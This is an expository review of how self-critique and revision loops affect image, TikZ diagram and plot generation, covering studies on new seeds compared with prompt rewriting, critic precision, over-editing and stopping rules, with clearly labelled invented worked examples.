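New seeds alone raised the overall score from 0.67 to 0.85, two-thirds of RAISE's total gain. Rewriting the prompts as well, with the same number of pictures, added only another 0.02. But this small difference combines a large gain on position with losses on counting and attributes. If the generator often gets the count right by chance, 32 tries will usually include a success, and rewriting mainly takes tries away from the original prompt.

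Position prompts are different, because if each had a 21% chance of yielding a correct picture each time, 32 pictures would almost always include one, yet the score reached only 0.52. The model choosing the pictures may have missed some correct ones, but more likely the generator almost never gets certain arrangements right from the original wording, and new wording makes them possible. Another loop in the same comparison, which only rewrites the prompt and makes four pictures, raised the position score from 0.21 to 0.49. Its counting score fell from 0.75 to 0.71, and its scores on the other kinds of prompt changed by no more than 0.01.

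RAISE's results by round show that little of its gain depends on looking at pictures. It scored 0.89 after one round of eight pictures, in which the model rewrote the prompt from the checklist alone because it had no picture to examine yet. The score rose to 0.92 after two rounds and 0.94 after up to four. Reflection can therefore account for at most 0.05 of the score, and the later rounds also added more draws and direct edits. When Jiang and colleagues removed the vision tools and editing in separate tests, the system scored 0.93 each time. Both tests kept the rewriting, so they don't measure its contribution.

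In one example, a chance result helped the system revise its prompt. The request was "a photo of a bear above a clock", and the first round put the bear behind the clock. In the second round, one of eight pictures happened to show the bear standing on top of the clock. The next prompt could then specify that position, and the third round kept it while improving the background and realism.

Two other papers are relevant to the comparison with new seeds. *ConceptMix++* (2025) compares using the original prompt five times with updating the prompt after each of five pictures, and uses the same measure to pick the best picture from each set. It recommends updating the prompt for users with a fixed budget and specific criteria. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), one vision-language model choosing from 16 pictures per prompt was right 60.8% of the time, while two models choosing together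 from the same pictures were right 64.7% of the time. An improvement that comes from a better picker could therefore easily be mistaken for an improvement in a loop's prompts.

### Keeping lessons across requests

SIDiffAgent, from February 2026, uses lessons from earlier requests on later ones. It writes a prompt, generates a picture with Qwen-Image and scores it out of ten. If the score is below eight, an editing model corrects the picture, up to twice. The system then stores a summary of what went well and badly at each step. For a new request, it finds the five most similar earlier ones and turns their lessons into advice for writing the prompt. For pictures of clocks, for example, the lesson was to ask for ten past ten from the start, which saves effort only if the user doesn't want a different time.

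Garg and colleagues added the parts of the system one at a time. The scores come from VQAScore, which uses a model to rate from 0 to 1 how well a picture matches its prompt. GenAI-Bench and DrawBench are sets of prompts, and the middle column covers the GenAI-Bench prompts that involve negation.

| Version | GenAI-Bench | Negation only | DrawBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator alone | 0.757 | 0.501 | 0.853 |
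| With the agent loop | 0.789 | 0.497 | 0.833 |
| Fixed negative prompt added | 0.818 | 0.684 | 0.808 |
| Negative prompt written for each request | 0.842 | 0.700 | 0.849 |
| Full system, first pass | 0.852 | 0.715 | 0.860 |
| Full system, second pass | 0.884 | 0.771 | 0.901 |

On DrawBench, the basic loop made the pictures worse on average, and only the full system beat the generator alone. Garg and colleagues describe cases in which repeated corrections improved some features and damaged others. In other cases, the agent added an unusual detail to the prompt that the generator couldn't draw, and the loop used its remaining attempts trying to fix a detail the user had never requested.

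The loop had no effect on the results for negation until the system used a negative prompt, a second text that lists unwanted things. At each step in making the image, the generator compares where the two prompts would lead and moves away from the negative one. An agent can therefore put "spoon" in the negative prompt instead of writing "no spoon" in the main one. Most of the improvement came from the fixed negative prompt, which can't name the unwanted object in each request, so it isn't clear why the scores rose.

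The gain from memory is smaller than the last row suggests. Memory switches on after 200 requests, and DrawBench has only 200, so the first pass ran without it. The second pass repeated the same 200 prompts with lessons from earlier attempts at them, much as a Reflexion agent retries a task. When Garg and colleagues filled the memory from GenAI-Bench instead, the DrawBench score rose only from 0.860 to 0.8725. That 0.0125 gain is hardly more than the 0.011 gap between the fourth and fifth rows, two versions that apparently both ran without memory on DrawBench. Advice from memory also sometimes made the new picture worse when similar earlier requests had ended differently.

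### Reflecting on the picture instead of the prompt

In *Thinking in Pictures*, Liu, Huang and colleagues tested reflection in two models that can read and produce images. Every condition used the same 200 of their visual puzzles, with tasks such as drawing the missing cell of a pattern or applying a rotation to a new shape. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, compared each picture with the right answer and had no information about which condition had produced it.

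| Condition | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image: score | Change | BAGEL: score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draw the answer directly | 59.1 | | 33.6 | |
| Write the answer in words, then draw | 66.5 | +7.4 | 39.7 | +6.1 |
| One round of reflection | 64.7 | +7.0 | 36.0 | +3.7 |
| Two rounds of reflection | 67.3 | +9.4 | 29.4 | −3.2 |

Some changes don't equal the difference between the scores because the judge rescored the direct drawings in different evaluation passes. The 95% confidence intervals for all six changes exclude zero. The score of BAGEL, an open model, rose after the first round, then fell by more than that gain in the second.

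The study calls the procedure "image self-reflection". The instructions for each puzzle were fixed, so the models apparently revised the picture and not a prompt. The study doesn't include the reflection instructions or specify whether the model edited its first picture or drew a new one. If the model could keep a picture it judged correct, some of Gemini's gain might again come from having a second attempt. The result is evidence that image models differ in how well they use their own pictures, but it doesn't show that rewriting prompts works.

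Writing the answer in words first helped Gemini about as much as one round of reflection, and it helped BAGEL more. In GenAgent and RAISE, too, much of the improvement came before the model saw any picture. A fair test of reflection should therefore start from a prompt the model has already thought through.

### A worked example: three red cups

Suppose a user asks for "three red cups to the left of a blue teapot, no spoon". All the pictures and numbers in this example are invented. The agent first turns the request into a checklist:

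1. There are exactly three cups.
2. Every cup is red.
3. There is one teapot, and it is blue.
4. Every cup is to the left of the teapot.
5. There is no spoon.

The agent sends the request to the generator unchanged. The picture shows three red cups and a blue teapot, but one cup is to the right of the teapot and a spoon lies in front, so items 4 and 5 fail.

A vague critique would be: "The arrangement is a little off and the scene looks cluttered. Make it closer to the request." This doesn't specify which objects to move or remove, so the rewriter might add soft light and a tidy kitchen instead.

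A precise critique would be: "The number of cups and all the colours are right, so keep them. Two cups are to the left of the teapot and one is to the right. There is a spoon in front of the teapot." The agent can now rewrite the prompt:

> Three (3) red cups are in a row on the left half of a bare table, with space between them. One blue teapot is on the right half. Nothing else is on the table.

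"The left half" is clearer than "to the left of a teapot", which could mean the viewer's left or the side with the teapot's spout. The new prompt leaves out the word "spoon" because naming an object can make it appear, as happened with the bananas. If the generator accepts a negative prompt, "spoon" can go there. The agent added the table itself, so a picture without one can still be correct, and the critic should keep checking pictures against the user's request rather than the new prompt.

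The next picture satisfies all five items. This is weak evidence that the new prompt is better, because the old one might also have produced a correct picture on a second try. To compare them, the experimenter runs both prompts with the same 20 new seeds and scores every picture without knowing which prompt produced it.

| Pictures out of 20 that meet the item | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
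| Exactly three cups | 15 | 14 |
| All colours right | 18 | 18 |
| All cups to the left | 9 | 17 |
| No spoon | 12 | 19 |
| Everything right | 4 | 11 |

The new prompt is probably better. If the two were equally good, a gap as large as 4 against 11 would appear only about one time in 20. A similar result from five seeds each, such as 1 against 3, would have been almost no evidence, because a gap at least that large would appear by chance about half the time.

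These rates also show how much of the loop's gain comes from a second attempt and how much from rewriting the prompt. The old prompt produces a correct picture 20% of the time. If a perfect critic rejects every wrong picture and the loop reruns the old prompt once, the success rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 36%. If the loop uses the new prompt for the second picture instead, the rate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 64%. Of the 44 points gained over a single picture, 16 come from the second attempt and 28 from the rewriting.

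The table shows that the new wording improved the position of the cups and the spoon but not the number of cups, which was right in 14 pictures, compared with 15 before. Most pictures already have three cups, so trying a few more seeds will probably produce the right number sooner than rewriting the prompt again.

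## Writing a critique that leads to the right edit

In the red cups example, only the precise critique specified which cup was out of place. Critiques of drawing code also vary in precision. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition*, the 2026 study of TikZ diagrams mentioned at the start, compared several kinds of critic on the same editing tasks. People rated thousands of the resulting pictures, so the study can show both whether a critic recognised a correct edit and whether its comments led to one.

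### One hundred edits to TikZ diagrams

The tasks come from a set that Reux, Acher and colleagues built by hand for *LLM Code Customization with Visual Results* (2025). Each task consists of a working TikZ program, 63 lines long on average, and a request for one change. Half the tasks involve cartoon animals and half scientific diagrams. In one task, the program draws a bee with two pairs of wings, and the request is to add a third.

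These edits were hard for the models of the time. GPT-4o got 27 of the 100 right, even when scored on the best of five attempts. Reux and colleagues also sorted 225 failed edits by cause. In 67, the model never found the part of the drawing it had to change. In 65, it found the part but changed it wrongly, and in 41 it made only some of the required changes.

The 2026 study turned the tasks into a loop. A model edits the program, a critic scores the result and comments on it, and the model revises, for up to five rounds. The researchers used two models, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a smaller open model (Qwen for short in what follows). They compared these critics:

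- **Code only:** a model reads the edited program.
- **Picture only:** a model looks at the render.
- **Code and picture:** a model gets both.
- **Property checklist:** a model breaks the request into separate visual properties and checks them one by one.
- **Image-analysis tools:** two critics examine the picture by means of code, one of them with segmentation, which divides a picture into regions.
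- **Fixed sentence:** a program always replies that the change is missing and asks the model to apply it.
- **Likeness score:** a program uses CLIP to measure how closely the render resembles pictures that people had rated perfect, and returns only a number.

Gemini judged both models' edits, but Qwen judged only its own. Each of the 20 pairings of editing model and critic ran through the 100 tasks three times. Eight annotators rated the results, and a perfectly applied edit received the top score of 5. Many of the 15,345 edits were duplicates, which left 3,907 distinct ones to rate. The annotators agreed closely (0.898 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), though most edits had only one rater.

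### Accepting edits that are wrong

A critic in this loop has to decide whether an edit is right and, if it isn't, explain how to repair it. A model can be good at one and poor at the other. To measure the decisions alone, the researchers counted only edits with the top mark as right and calculated three figures:

```
precision = perfect edits accepted / all edits accepted
recall    = perfect edits accepted / all perfect edits
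F1        = 2 x precision x recall / (precision + recall)
```

Low precision means the critic often accepts imperfect edits, and low recall means it often rejects perfect ones. F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. Each critic gave a score, and the table uses the cut-off that produced that critic's best F1. The last column is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and people's ratings.

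| Critic and edits | Evidence | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini on its own edits | Code | 0.683 | 0.967 | 0.801 | 0.172 |
| | Picture | 0.762 | 0.822 | 0.791 | 0.456 |
| | Both | 0.712 | 0.952 | 0.815 | 0.448 |
| Gemini on Qwen's edits | Code | 0.533 | 0.937 | 0.680 | 0.718 |
| | Picture | 0.674 | 0.919 | 0.778 | 0.709 |
| | Both | 0.691 | 0.857 | 0.765 | 0.765 |
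| Qwen on its own edits | Code | 0.302 | 0.950 | 0.458 | 0.620 |
| | Picture | 0.316 | 0.783 | 0.450 | 0.487 |
| | Both | 0.277 | 0.897 | 0.423 | 0.616 |

Gemini's 0.815 is the highest F1 in the study, but it is only about 0.06 above what a critic would score by accepting all of Gemini's edits without looking at the picture. The segmentation critic got its best result on those edits, an F1 of 0.751, with a cut-off of zero, which accepts everything. Its precision was 60.1% because 60.1% of the edits were perfect.

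Suppose 60 of 100 edits are perfect. With the precision and recall behind its 0.815 score, Gemini would accept 57 of the perfect edits and 23 of the 40 imperfect ones, a false acceptance rate of 58%. Each false acceptance ends the loop with a faulty picture.

The correlations better show what Gemini could detect. Its scores followed people's ratings much more closely for Qwen's edits than for its own, probably in part because Gemini's failures were near misses, while Qwen's were often obvious. Gemini may also miss the same mistakes when judging that it makes when editing, but no other strong model judged its edits, so the study can't separate the two explanations. Gemini needed the picture to tell a good edit from a slightly better one. When it judged its own edits from the code alone, its scores had little correlation with people's ratings (0.172), although the F1 was still 0.801.

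Qwen instead gave full or nearly full marks to far too many of its own edits, although its scores ranked them moderately well. Only about 30% of the edits it passed were perfect, compared with 20–24% of first drafts, so a pass from Qwen was very weak evidence that an edit was perfect.

More elaborate checking didn't help. The property checklist lowered F1 in all three combinations of critic and editing model, with the largest drop, to 0.578, when Gemini judged Qwen's edits. The better of the two tool-based critics matched plain Gemini on Gemini's edits (0.814) and did worse on Qwen's (0.669).

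Earlier critics made the opposite mistake. In 2025, Reux and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini both the original picture and the edited one. It rejected 28 of 100 correct edits but accepted only 20 of 232 wrong ones, though the wrong edits came from weaker models and were probably easier to spot. The researchers included the original because they had first tested Llama 3.2 Vision with only the edited picture, and a critic can't check an instruction like "Make the cat wider" without seeing the original cat.

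False acceptance is also a problem for agents that edit published figures. *SciDiagramEdit* (2026) describes a single "looks done" judgement by the editing model as the most common way an edit fails. It recommends a strict reviewer that looks at the render, lists every missing part of the request and every visual flaw, and sends the figure back if the list isn't empty. This is sensible, but the property checklist results suggest that listing the points to check won't by itself make a lenient model strict.

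### Comparing critiques with a fixed sentence

The fixed sentence contains no information about the picture, so any gain from it comes from trying again, as with the bare failure notice in Verma's experiment with small code models. A real critique has to produce a larger gain than the fixed sentence to show that its content is useful. These are the approximate numbers of perfect edits out of 100.

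| Critic | Qwen edits | Gemini edits |
|---|---|---|
| None (first draft) | 20–24 | 75 |
| Fixed sentence | 28–30 | below 75 |
| The editing model itself | about the same as the fixed sentence | 77 |
| Gemini | 33–36 | (as above) |
| Likeness to perfect pictures | 28–30 | 85 |

Qwen's work improved when it revised using its own critiques, but no more than when a program sent it the same message every time. Comparing the revisions only with the first draft would have made the critiques seem responsible for the improvement.

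Qwen's comments may still have helped. The fixed sentence never accepts an edit, but Qwen accepted many wrong ones, which ended those loops early. Stopping early could have cancelled out the benefit of its comments. Running Qwen's critiques for the full five rounds, whatever their verdict, would have tested this.

The break-even rule explains why the fixed sentence helped Qwen and harmed Gemini. About 22% of Qwen's drafts were right, so revision improves accuracy overall if the fix rate is more than 0.28 times the break rate, and almost any change is worth trying. Gemini had 75% right, so its fix rate has to be more than three times its break rate. Telling Gemini that an edit is missing when the edit is already perfect can lead it to spoil the edit.

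With Gemini's critiques, Qwen made up to 17 more perfect edits. Much of that gain came from trying again, since the fixed sentence also helped, but about five or six of the extra edits probably came from what the critiques said. When decisions were based on the likeness score, without any comments, Qwen finished no higher than with the fixed sentence. Gemini's comments helped Qwen more when Gemini could read the code, with or without the picture, perhaps because it could then refer to the lines that Qwen had to change.

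A stronger model supplied the critiques, so this isn't self-reflection. The result shows that a stronger model makes a better critic, but not that a different model does. Testing that would also require Qwen to judge Gemini's edits, which it never did.

When Gemini judged its own work, the best version of the loop raised the number of perfect edits from 75 to about 77. The study's abstract reports a gain of five. Either gain is small, and a difference of a few edits in 100 could be due to chance.

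Gemini reached 85 with the likeness score, but that score depends on an external label. The researchers ran this critic last, when they already had pictures that people had rated as perfect answers to each request. A high score therefore meant that the loop had reached a known right answer and should stop. As with the answer keys in the early experiments, this protects right drafts from revision. If it protected all of them, Gemini repaired 10 of its 25 wrong drafts in four rounds, which requires fixing only about 12% of the remaining wrong drafts per round. Gemini could evidently make more correct repairs than its own loop kept, but it lacked a reliable way to tell when an edit was right.

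Bare verdicts do similar damage in other tasks. *CriticGEC* (2026) reports tests in which a Qwen3 model corrected Chinese grammar and then revised its corrections once. Full critiques from a specially trained critic raised the main score from 19.0 to 46.4. When the researchers shortened that critic's output to "Incorrect; please try again" or a statement that the answer was correct, the model found slightly more errors but also made many more needless changes. A Qwen3 critic without the special training lowered the score.

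Detailed comments can thus help much more than a verdict, if they are right. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with a critic that had the correct answers and gave hints without revealing them. Given up to ten attempts at a set of competition mathematics problems, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% with the hints and 46.7% when told only that its answers were wrong.

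### Four properties of a useful critique

To find out what separated good critiques from bad ones, the TikZ researchers read 138 sampled steps, each consisting of an edit, a critique and the next edit. Some critiques were simply false, because the critic had imagined something in the picture or misunderstood the request. Others were true but didn't help. The critiques that led to perfect edits had most or all of four properties:

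- **Precise:** it says exactly what is wrong and where.
- **Guiding:** it says what to do about the fault.
- **Complete:** it covers every fault that stands between the draft and a correct edit.
- **Tied to the original instruction:** it judges the picture by what the user asked for, and doesn't drift into general comments on the drawing.

The bee can illustrate all four. Suppose the model's draft adds a single new bright blue wing on the right, although the four original wings are pale blue-grey. The draft and the critiques in this table are invented.

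| Property | Bad critique | Good critique |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | "The wings look wrong." | "The bee has two wings on the left and three on the right. The new one is bright blue and the others are pale blue-grey." |
| Guiding | "The wings don't match." | "Draw the new wings in the same loop as the old ones, so that both sides match." |
| Complete | "Add the missing wing on the left." | "Add the missing wing on the left, and make both new wings pale blue-grey." |
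| Tied to the instruction | "The bee has no legs and its stripes are uneven. Add six legs." | "The request was for a third pair of wings, and only half of that pair is there. Leave the body and stripes alone." |

The bad critique about the missing wing is true, precise and guiding, but a model that followed it would still fail, producing two bright blue wings. The critique about the legs would probably produce a visible change, which could make the loop look productive even though the bee still lacked its sixth wing.

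A guiding critique is easier to write with the program in view. The bee's wings come from a loop over a list of two styles:

```
\foreach \s [count=\i from -1] in {lower wing, upper wing}
    \fill [style=\s, shift={(16,56)}, rotate=\i*32] ...
```

The counter *i* starts at −1, so the loop turns the lower wings by −32 degrees and the upper wings by 0. A third entry in the list would produce a further pair, turned by 32 degrees. A critic that has read this code can write a critique with all four properties:

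> The request was for a third pair of wings. The draft has only one new wing, on the right, and it is bright blue instead of pale blue-grey. Delete the separate command that draws it. Define a style called "third wing" with the same fill as "upper wing", and add it to the list in the wing loop. Change nothing else.

The revision then needs one new style and one longer list:

```
third wing/.style={fill=BlueGrey50}
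\foreach \s [count=\i from -1] in {lower wing, upper wing, third wing}
```

The critic should also look at the new render, because wings at 32 degrees might cover the bee's head. The last sentence of the critique matters too, because in 19 of the 225 failures from 2025, the model made the right change but also altered something it should have left alone.

*EdiTikZ* (Greisinger, Zhao and Eger, 2026) measured how much the code helps a model describe a diagram. Qwen3.6-27B compared two versions of a TikZ figure and listed the changes that would turn one into the other. When it had the code and both renders, 50% of its lists contained at least one error. With only the renders, 80% did, and mistakes about numbers rose from 1% to 8.5%. This task is close to a critic's job, except that a critic compares a picture with a request, not with another finished picture. Completeness was the hardest part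 even with the code, and 34% of the lists left something out.

The evidence for the four properties is weaker than the evidence for the study's other findings. The researchers derived the properties by reading critiques after the fact, and they don't report how often critiques with only some of them succeeded. Clear critiques may also come mostly from easy tasks, where the fault is obvious and the fix is short. A stronger test would remove one property at a time from a correct critique and give each version to the same model with the same draft.

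Work on video captions offers some support. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked trained experts to critique captions that a model had drafted. The researchers judged the critiques by whether they were accurate, complete and constructive, which roughly covers the first three properties in the list. Models trained on critiques that were better in these respects performed better. This tests critiques as training material, so it doesn't settle how much each property matters when a model revises a drawing.

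### Correct critiques that the model doesn't apply

In most of the sampled steps of the TikZ study, the revision was neither better nor worse than the draft. Sometimes the model applied only part of a correct critique. Other times it returned the same code or made what the researchers call invisible changes, such as reformatting the program, adding comments or shifting the whole picture. They attribute most of these failures to Qwen's difficulty following instructions, although overconfidence in the existing draft may also have contributed.

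Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, isolated this weakness by using feedback that was certain to be correct. Nineteen models wrote short texts under rules that a program could check, such as an exact word count or a list of forbidden words. After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation, and the model could revise up to eight times. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the rules in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a text-only relative of the Qwen model in the TikZ study, did so in 40.0%. When a text needed a small change in length, from cutting 10 words to adding 20, it typically left the length unchanged.

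When they started from identical drafts, Llama 3.1 8B reached the exact length in 76.2% of cases and the larger Qwen3 14B in 17.1%, so better first drafts don't explain the gap between models.

Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the type of rule, contained a draft identical to an earlier one. When a draft repeated, the experimenters tried deleting the earlier conversation and keeping only the current draft and its list of violations. For two small models working on exact lengths, this raised the chance of a new draft at the next step by 42 and 49 percentage points, but final success by only 11 and 5 points. Anchoring on old drafts therefore explained some of the failures, and in much of the rest the models couldn't make the requested change.

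Stronger models can also fail to use good feedback when the task is harder. In the *Feedback Friction* experiments, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking still had some questions wrong after ten rounds of hints. On each of the four test sets examined, a second model attributed between 63% and 100% of these failures to Claude not using clear, accurate feedback. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now old, and the near-perfect scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 suggest that the leading models rarely fail to follow a simple, explicit correction, but a word count is much easier to act on than a comment about the shape of a wing.

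A critique's value depends partly on the model that applies it. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, showed this on writing tasks by separately varying the model that wrote the critique and the model that applied it. When a larger model wrote the critique, a judge rated the critique more highly, but the revised text improved little more than it did with a smaller model's critique. When a larger model applied the same critique, it followed the advice more closely and the text improved more. They then trained critics based on whether the revising model followed the advice and improved the intended part of the text.

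Their result seems to conflict with the TikZ study, in which Qwen gained more from a stronger critic than from its own critiques. One difference is that a TikZ critique can include the exact repair, such as adding a third entry to a particular list. Advice such as "make the argument more vivid" leaves the reviser to work out what to change, however well it is worded. For a weak editing model, the guidance in a critique should therefore be as close as possible to the actual code change.

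## Deciding whether to revise, keep or stop

A critic that looks closely will find something to improve in almost any picture. The agent therefore has to decide whether fixing a fault is worth the risk of an edit and, after the edit, which version to keep. Yang (2026, *When Visual Critique Helps and Hurts*) studied the decision whether to edit using scientific plots, where an edit meant to tidy a label can also damage the data.

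### Two critics for a hundred plots

The tasks come from MatPlotBench, a set of 100 requests for scientific figures, each with raw data and a human-checked reference figure. For each task, a single model wrote out the request in more detail, wrote a Python program and fixed any crashes. The same model then looked at the rendered figure, criticised it and revised the code, and could go through this visual stage up to three times. Yang ran this procedure with three models, each using its own feedback.

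Yang compared two prompts for the critique. Under the free-form prompt, the critic gives step-by-step instructions for meeting the request and may also suggest improvements to clarity and appearance. Under the structured prompt, the critic first describes what the figure shows, how it differs from the request and what in the code probably causes the difference. It then lists repairs and identifies the correct parts to leave unchanged. Neither prompt gives the critic the option of leaving the whole figure unchanged.

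GPT-5.4 then judged the final figures against a rubric covering the request, the structure, the way the figure represents the data, and readability.

| Model | Free-form critique | Structured critique | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.0 | 78.4 | +8.4 | 5.3 to 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.9 | 80.1 | +1.2 | −1.6 to 3.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76.9 | 77.5 | +0.6 | −1.2 to 2.8 |

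Only Gemini's gain is clearly larger than chance would produce. It was just as large (8.8 points) on the 70 tasks that Yang had not looked at while writing the prompt, and scores from two other judge models showed gains of about the same size. Longer critiques don't explain it, since the structured critic used fewer tokens per call. But the structured prompt both changed the format and added the instruction to preserve correct parts, so the study can't separate their effects.

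Both columns show figures after revision, so we can't tell from the table whether revising beats keeping the draft. Yang's closest test of that used GPT-5.4-mini and scored figures by averaging their rubric score with their likeness to the reference figure. Single drafts averaged 66.7, and the full procedure with the free-form critic averaged 71.6. But five of the single drafts produced no figure. The other 95 averaged 69.7, so more than half of the gain came from getting the code to run.

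### Over-editing

The structured critique helped most when the free-form figure was poor. Yang grouped the tasks by how closely the free-form figure resembled the reference. Gemini's rubric score rose by 12 and 17 points in the two lowest groups, compared with 4 and 3 in the two highest. GPT-5.4-mini gained 11 and 9 points in the lowest groups and lost 3.2 and 0.1 in the highest. Claude Haiku 4.5 also gained on poor figures and lost slightly on good ones.

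Part of this pattern would appear even if the two critiques were equally good, because a figure that came out badly in one run will often come out better in the next, while a good one has more room to get worse. This can't explain why Gemini improved in every group, but it could explain the small losses of the other two models.

Individual cases show how revision helped or hurt. In one, a stacked bar chart had the right form, but its values didn't match the table supplied with the request. The structured critic reported the mismatch, and the score rose by 39 points after revision. In another, a set of histograms was already close to the request, but the critic raised further issues. The revision changed working code, and the score fell by 27 points. In a third, a minor criticism of the styling of a sunburst chart (a pie chart with several rings) led to a failed repair, and the score fell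 by 76 points.

The last two are cases of over-editing, in which revision makes a good draft worse. Plotting code is prone to this because a program may handle spacing and labels in the same lines as the data or the axes.

Yang examined 30 tasks, including 17 in which the structured critique had made the figure worse, and sorted those 17 by cause. In 13, the main problem was the edit. In three, the critic had misread the picture, and in one, an ambiguous request led to a harmful repair. All ten cases that started from a good figure were among the 13. A critic that read pictures more accurately would therefore have prevented few of the 17 failures. Yang chose the cases for diagnosis, though, so the counts don't show how common each cause is in general.

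### Telling the model to leave good plots alone

One remedy is a gate, an instruction that lets the critic decide a figure needs no revision. Yang tried one with GPT-5.4-mini on the same 30 tasks, again averaging the rubric score with similarity to the reference.

| Tasks | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Ten easy ones that the critique had made worse | 76.3 | 79.1 |
| Ten hard ones that the critique had improved | 74.8 | 63.4 |
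| All 30 | 63.7 | 62.2 |

The gate protected some good figures, but it also blocked two necessary repairs in the hard group and reduced three structural repairs to minor ones. Adding an instruction to keep edits small lowered the overall average further, to 60.7.

These results probably exaggerate both effects. Yang had picked the easy group because its plots got worse and the hard group because its plots got better, so a rerun without the gate would also tend to raise scores in the easy group and lower them in the hard group. One of the failures in the hard group came from the rendering software, not the gate. Taken at face value, the results mean that the gate would help overall only if easy plots of this kind outnumbered hard ones by more than four to one.

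The gate failed partly because it tested whether the figure looked good enough and ignored how much an edit could improve it. Suppose a critic estimates an 80% chance that a plot is fine, and an unnecessary edit lowers the score by 5 points on average. If the suspected fault is a wrong data column, and correcting it would add 40 points, editing has an expected gain of 0.2 × 40 = 8 points and an expected loss of 0.8 × 5 = 4, so the agent should edit. If the suspected fault is a crowded legend, and fixing it would add 3 points, the expected gain is only 0.6, so the agent should leave the plot alone. The numbers are invented, and a model may estimate such chances badly, but the example shows why one instruction to be cautious can't suit both faults.

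### Three rules for ending the loop

Even if the first edit is worth making, the agent must decide when to stop. The common rules are:

- **A fixed number of rounds:** the loop runs a set number of times and returns the last version.
- **A satisfied critic:** the loop ends when the critique finds nothing left to fix.
- **The best version so far:** a new version replaces the old one only if it compares well with it. This rule decides what to return, so it needs one of the other two, or a target score, to end the loop.

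Fixing the number of rounds in advance takes little compute and doesn't depend on the critic's judgement, but no single number suits every task. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Liu, Mao and colleagues, 2025) found that answers to multiple-choice questions usually settled after one round, while removing toxic language from text took about six rounds. Many extra rounds can add almost nothing to a drawing, as GPT-6 Astra's results with a fourfold budget showed.

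If a loop stops only when the critic approves, its length depends on how strict the critic is. In *ATLAS* (2026), the critic often accepted the first draft, so on most questions the loop ended after one critique. One variant in that study doesn't allow approval until the model has written at least two revisions. In *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026), the critic never approved anything, so every loop ran to its limit.

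Shrivastava's experiment compared stopping rules fairly by applying them all to the same drafts. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 60 questions using supplied passages and revised each answer until it had six versions. Shrivastava then determined where each rule would have stopped. The sixth version averaged 0.670 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Versions written | Change in score | Change in tokens |
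|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first draft | 1 | +0.030 | −86% |
| Stop after three versions | 3 | +0.001 | −53% |
| Stop when the meaning stops changing | 3.9 | −0.004 | −38% |
| Stop when the critic approves | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Return the version that the judge scores highest | 2.7 | +0.115 | +170% |

The changes in the first three rows are small enough to be chance. The first draft was as good as the sixth version, so stopping early saved tokens but didn't improve the answers. Shrivastava concludes that choosing the best version matters more than choosing when to stop. The result in the last row is inflated because the same judge chose the version and scored it, as in Sansford and colleagues' tests with web pages. The judge also had the correct answers, which a model working from its own feedback doesn't have.

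### Keeping the best version

If the comparison is reliable, keeping the best version makes a bad edit harmless, since the agent discards it and loses only the cost of the round. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models*, worked out when another round is worth that cost. Let c be the cost of a round and β the value of one unit of score. Under their assumptions, the best policy comes down to a simple test:

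```
continue while  β x (expected rise in the best score) > c
```

Suppose a round costs one cent and the user would pay two cents for one more point on a ten-point scale. Another round is then worth running only if it is expected to raise the best score by more than half a point. Hammar and colleagues prove that if the expected gain shrinks as the best score improves, the agent can use the same cut-off throughout and stop as soon as the best score reaches it.

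In tests on 50 programming problems with three commercial models, most of the improvement came in the first three or four rounds, while costs kept rising steadily. Stopping by the rule gave better value than any fixed number of rounds from one to six. But each score came from running the program and measuring its time and memory use. An agent that draws a tiger has no such measurement, so it would have to estimate the score itself.

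*M3* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a model's own comparisons to decide which pictures to keep. A vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, turns the request into a checklist. When a picture fails an item, Qwen writes an instruction, such as adding an orange note, and a separate editing model changes the picture. Qwen then compares the result with the best picture so far and labels it "better", "worse" or "same". The new picture replaces the old one only if it is labelled "better". M3 skips an item after two unsuccessful attempts and goes through the checklist at most five times.

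On a harder version of the GenEval test, M3 raised the overall score of the generator Qwen-Image from 0.81 to 0.87 and its position score from 0.26 to 0.54. The paper calls the improvement monotonic, meaning that the picture never gets worse, but this holds only as judged by Qwen. On another test, the overall score rose from 0.522 to 0.532, but the score for following the prompt fell from 0.885 to 0.882.

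M3's ablations, experiments that change one part of a system at a time, tested the type of checklist and the number of rounds. A checklist written by the model did better on position and on text within pictures, while one produced by fixed rules did better on style. Most pictures stopped improving after three to five rounds. No ablation removes the comparison and accepts every edit, so the results don't show how much the comparison contributes, and most of the improvement may come from the editing model.

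One of the paper's examples shows how an over-edited image can pass the comparison. The request was for "a photo of four cell phones". M3 added colour variety to its checklist and recoloured the phones blue, green, purple and red. The paper presents this as aesthetic awareness, but a user who wanted four ordinary phones would have preferred the draft.

The break-even rule implies that the comparison has to become more accurate as the picture improves. Suppose that helpful and harmful edits are equally large. In the first round, perhaps 40% of edits help and 20% harm, so even an agent that keeps every edit improves the picture on average. Once the easy faults are fixed, perhaps 5% help and 30% harm. The agent then has to be at least six times as likely to keep a helpful edit as a harmful one to avoid making the picture worse on average.

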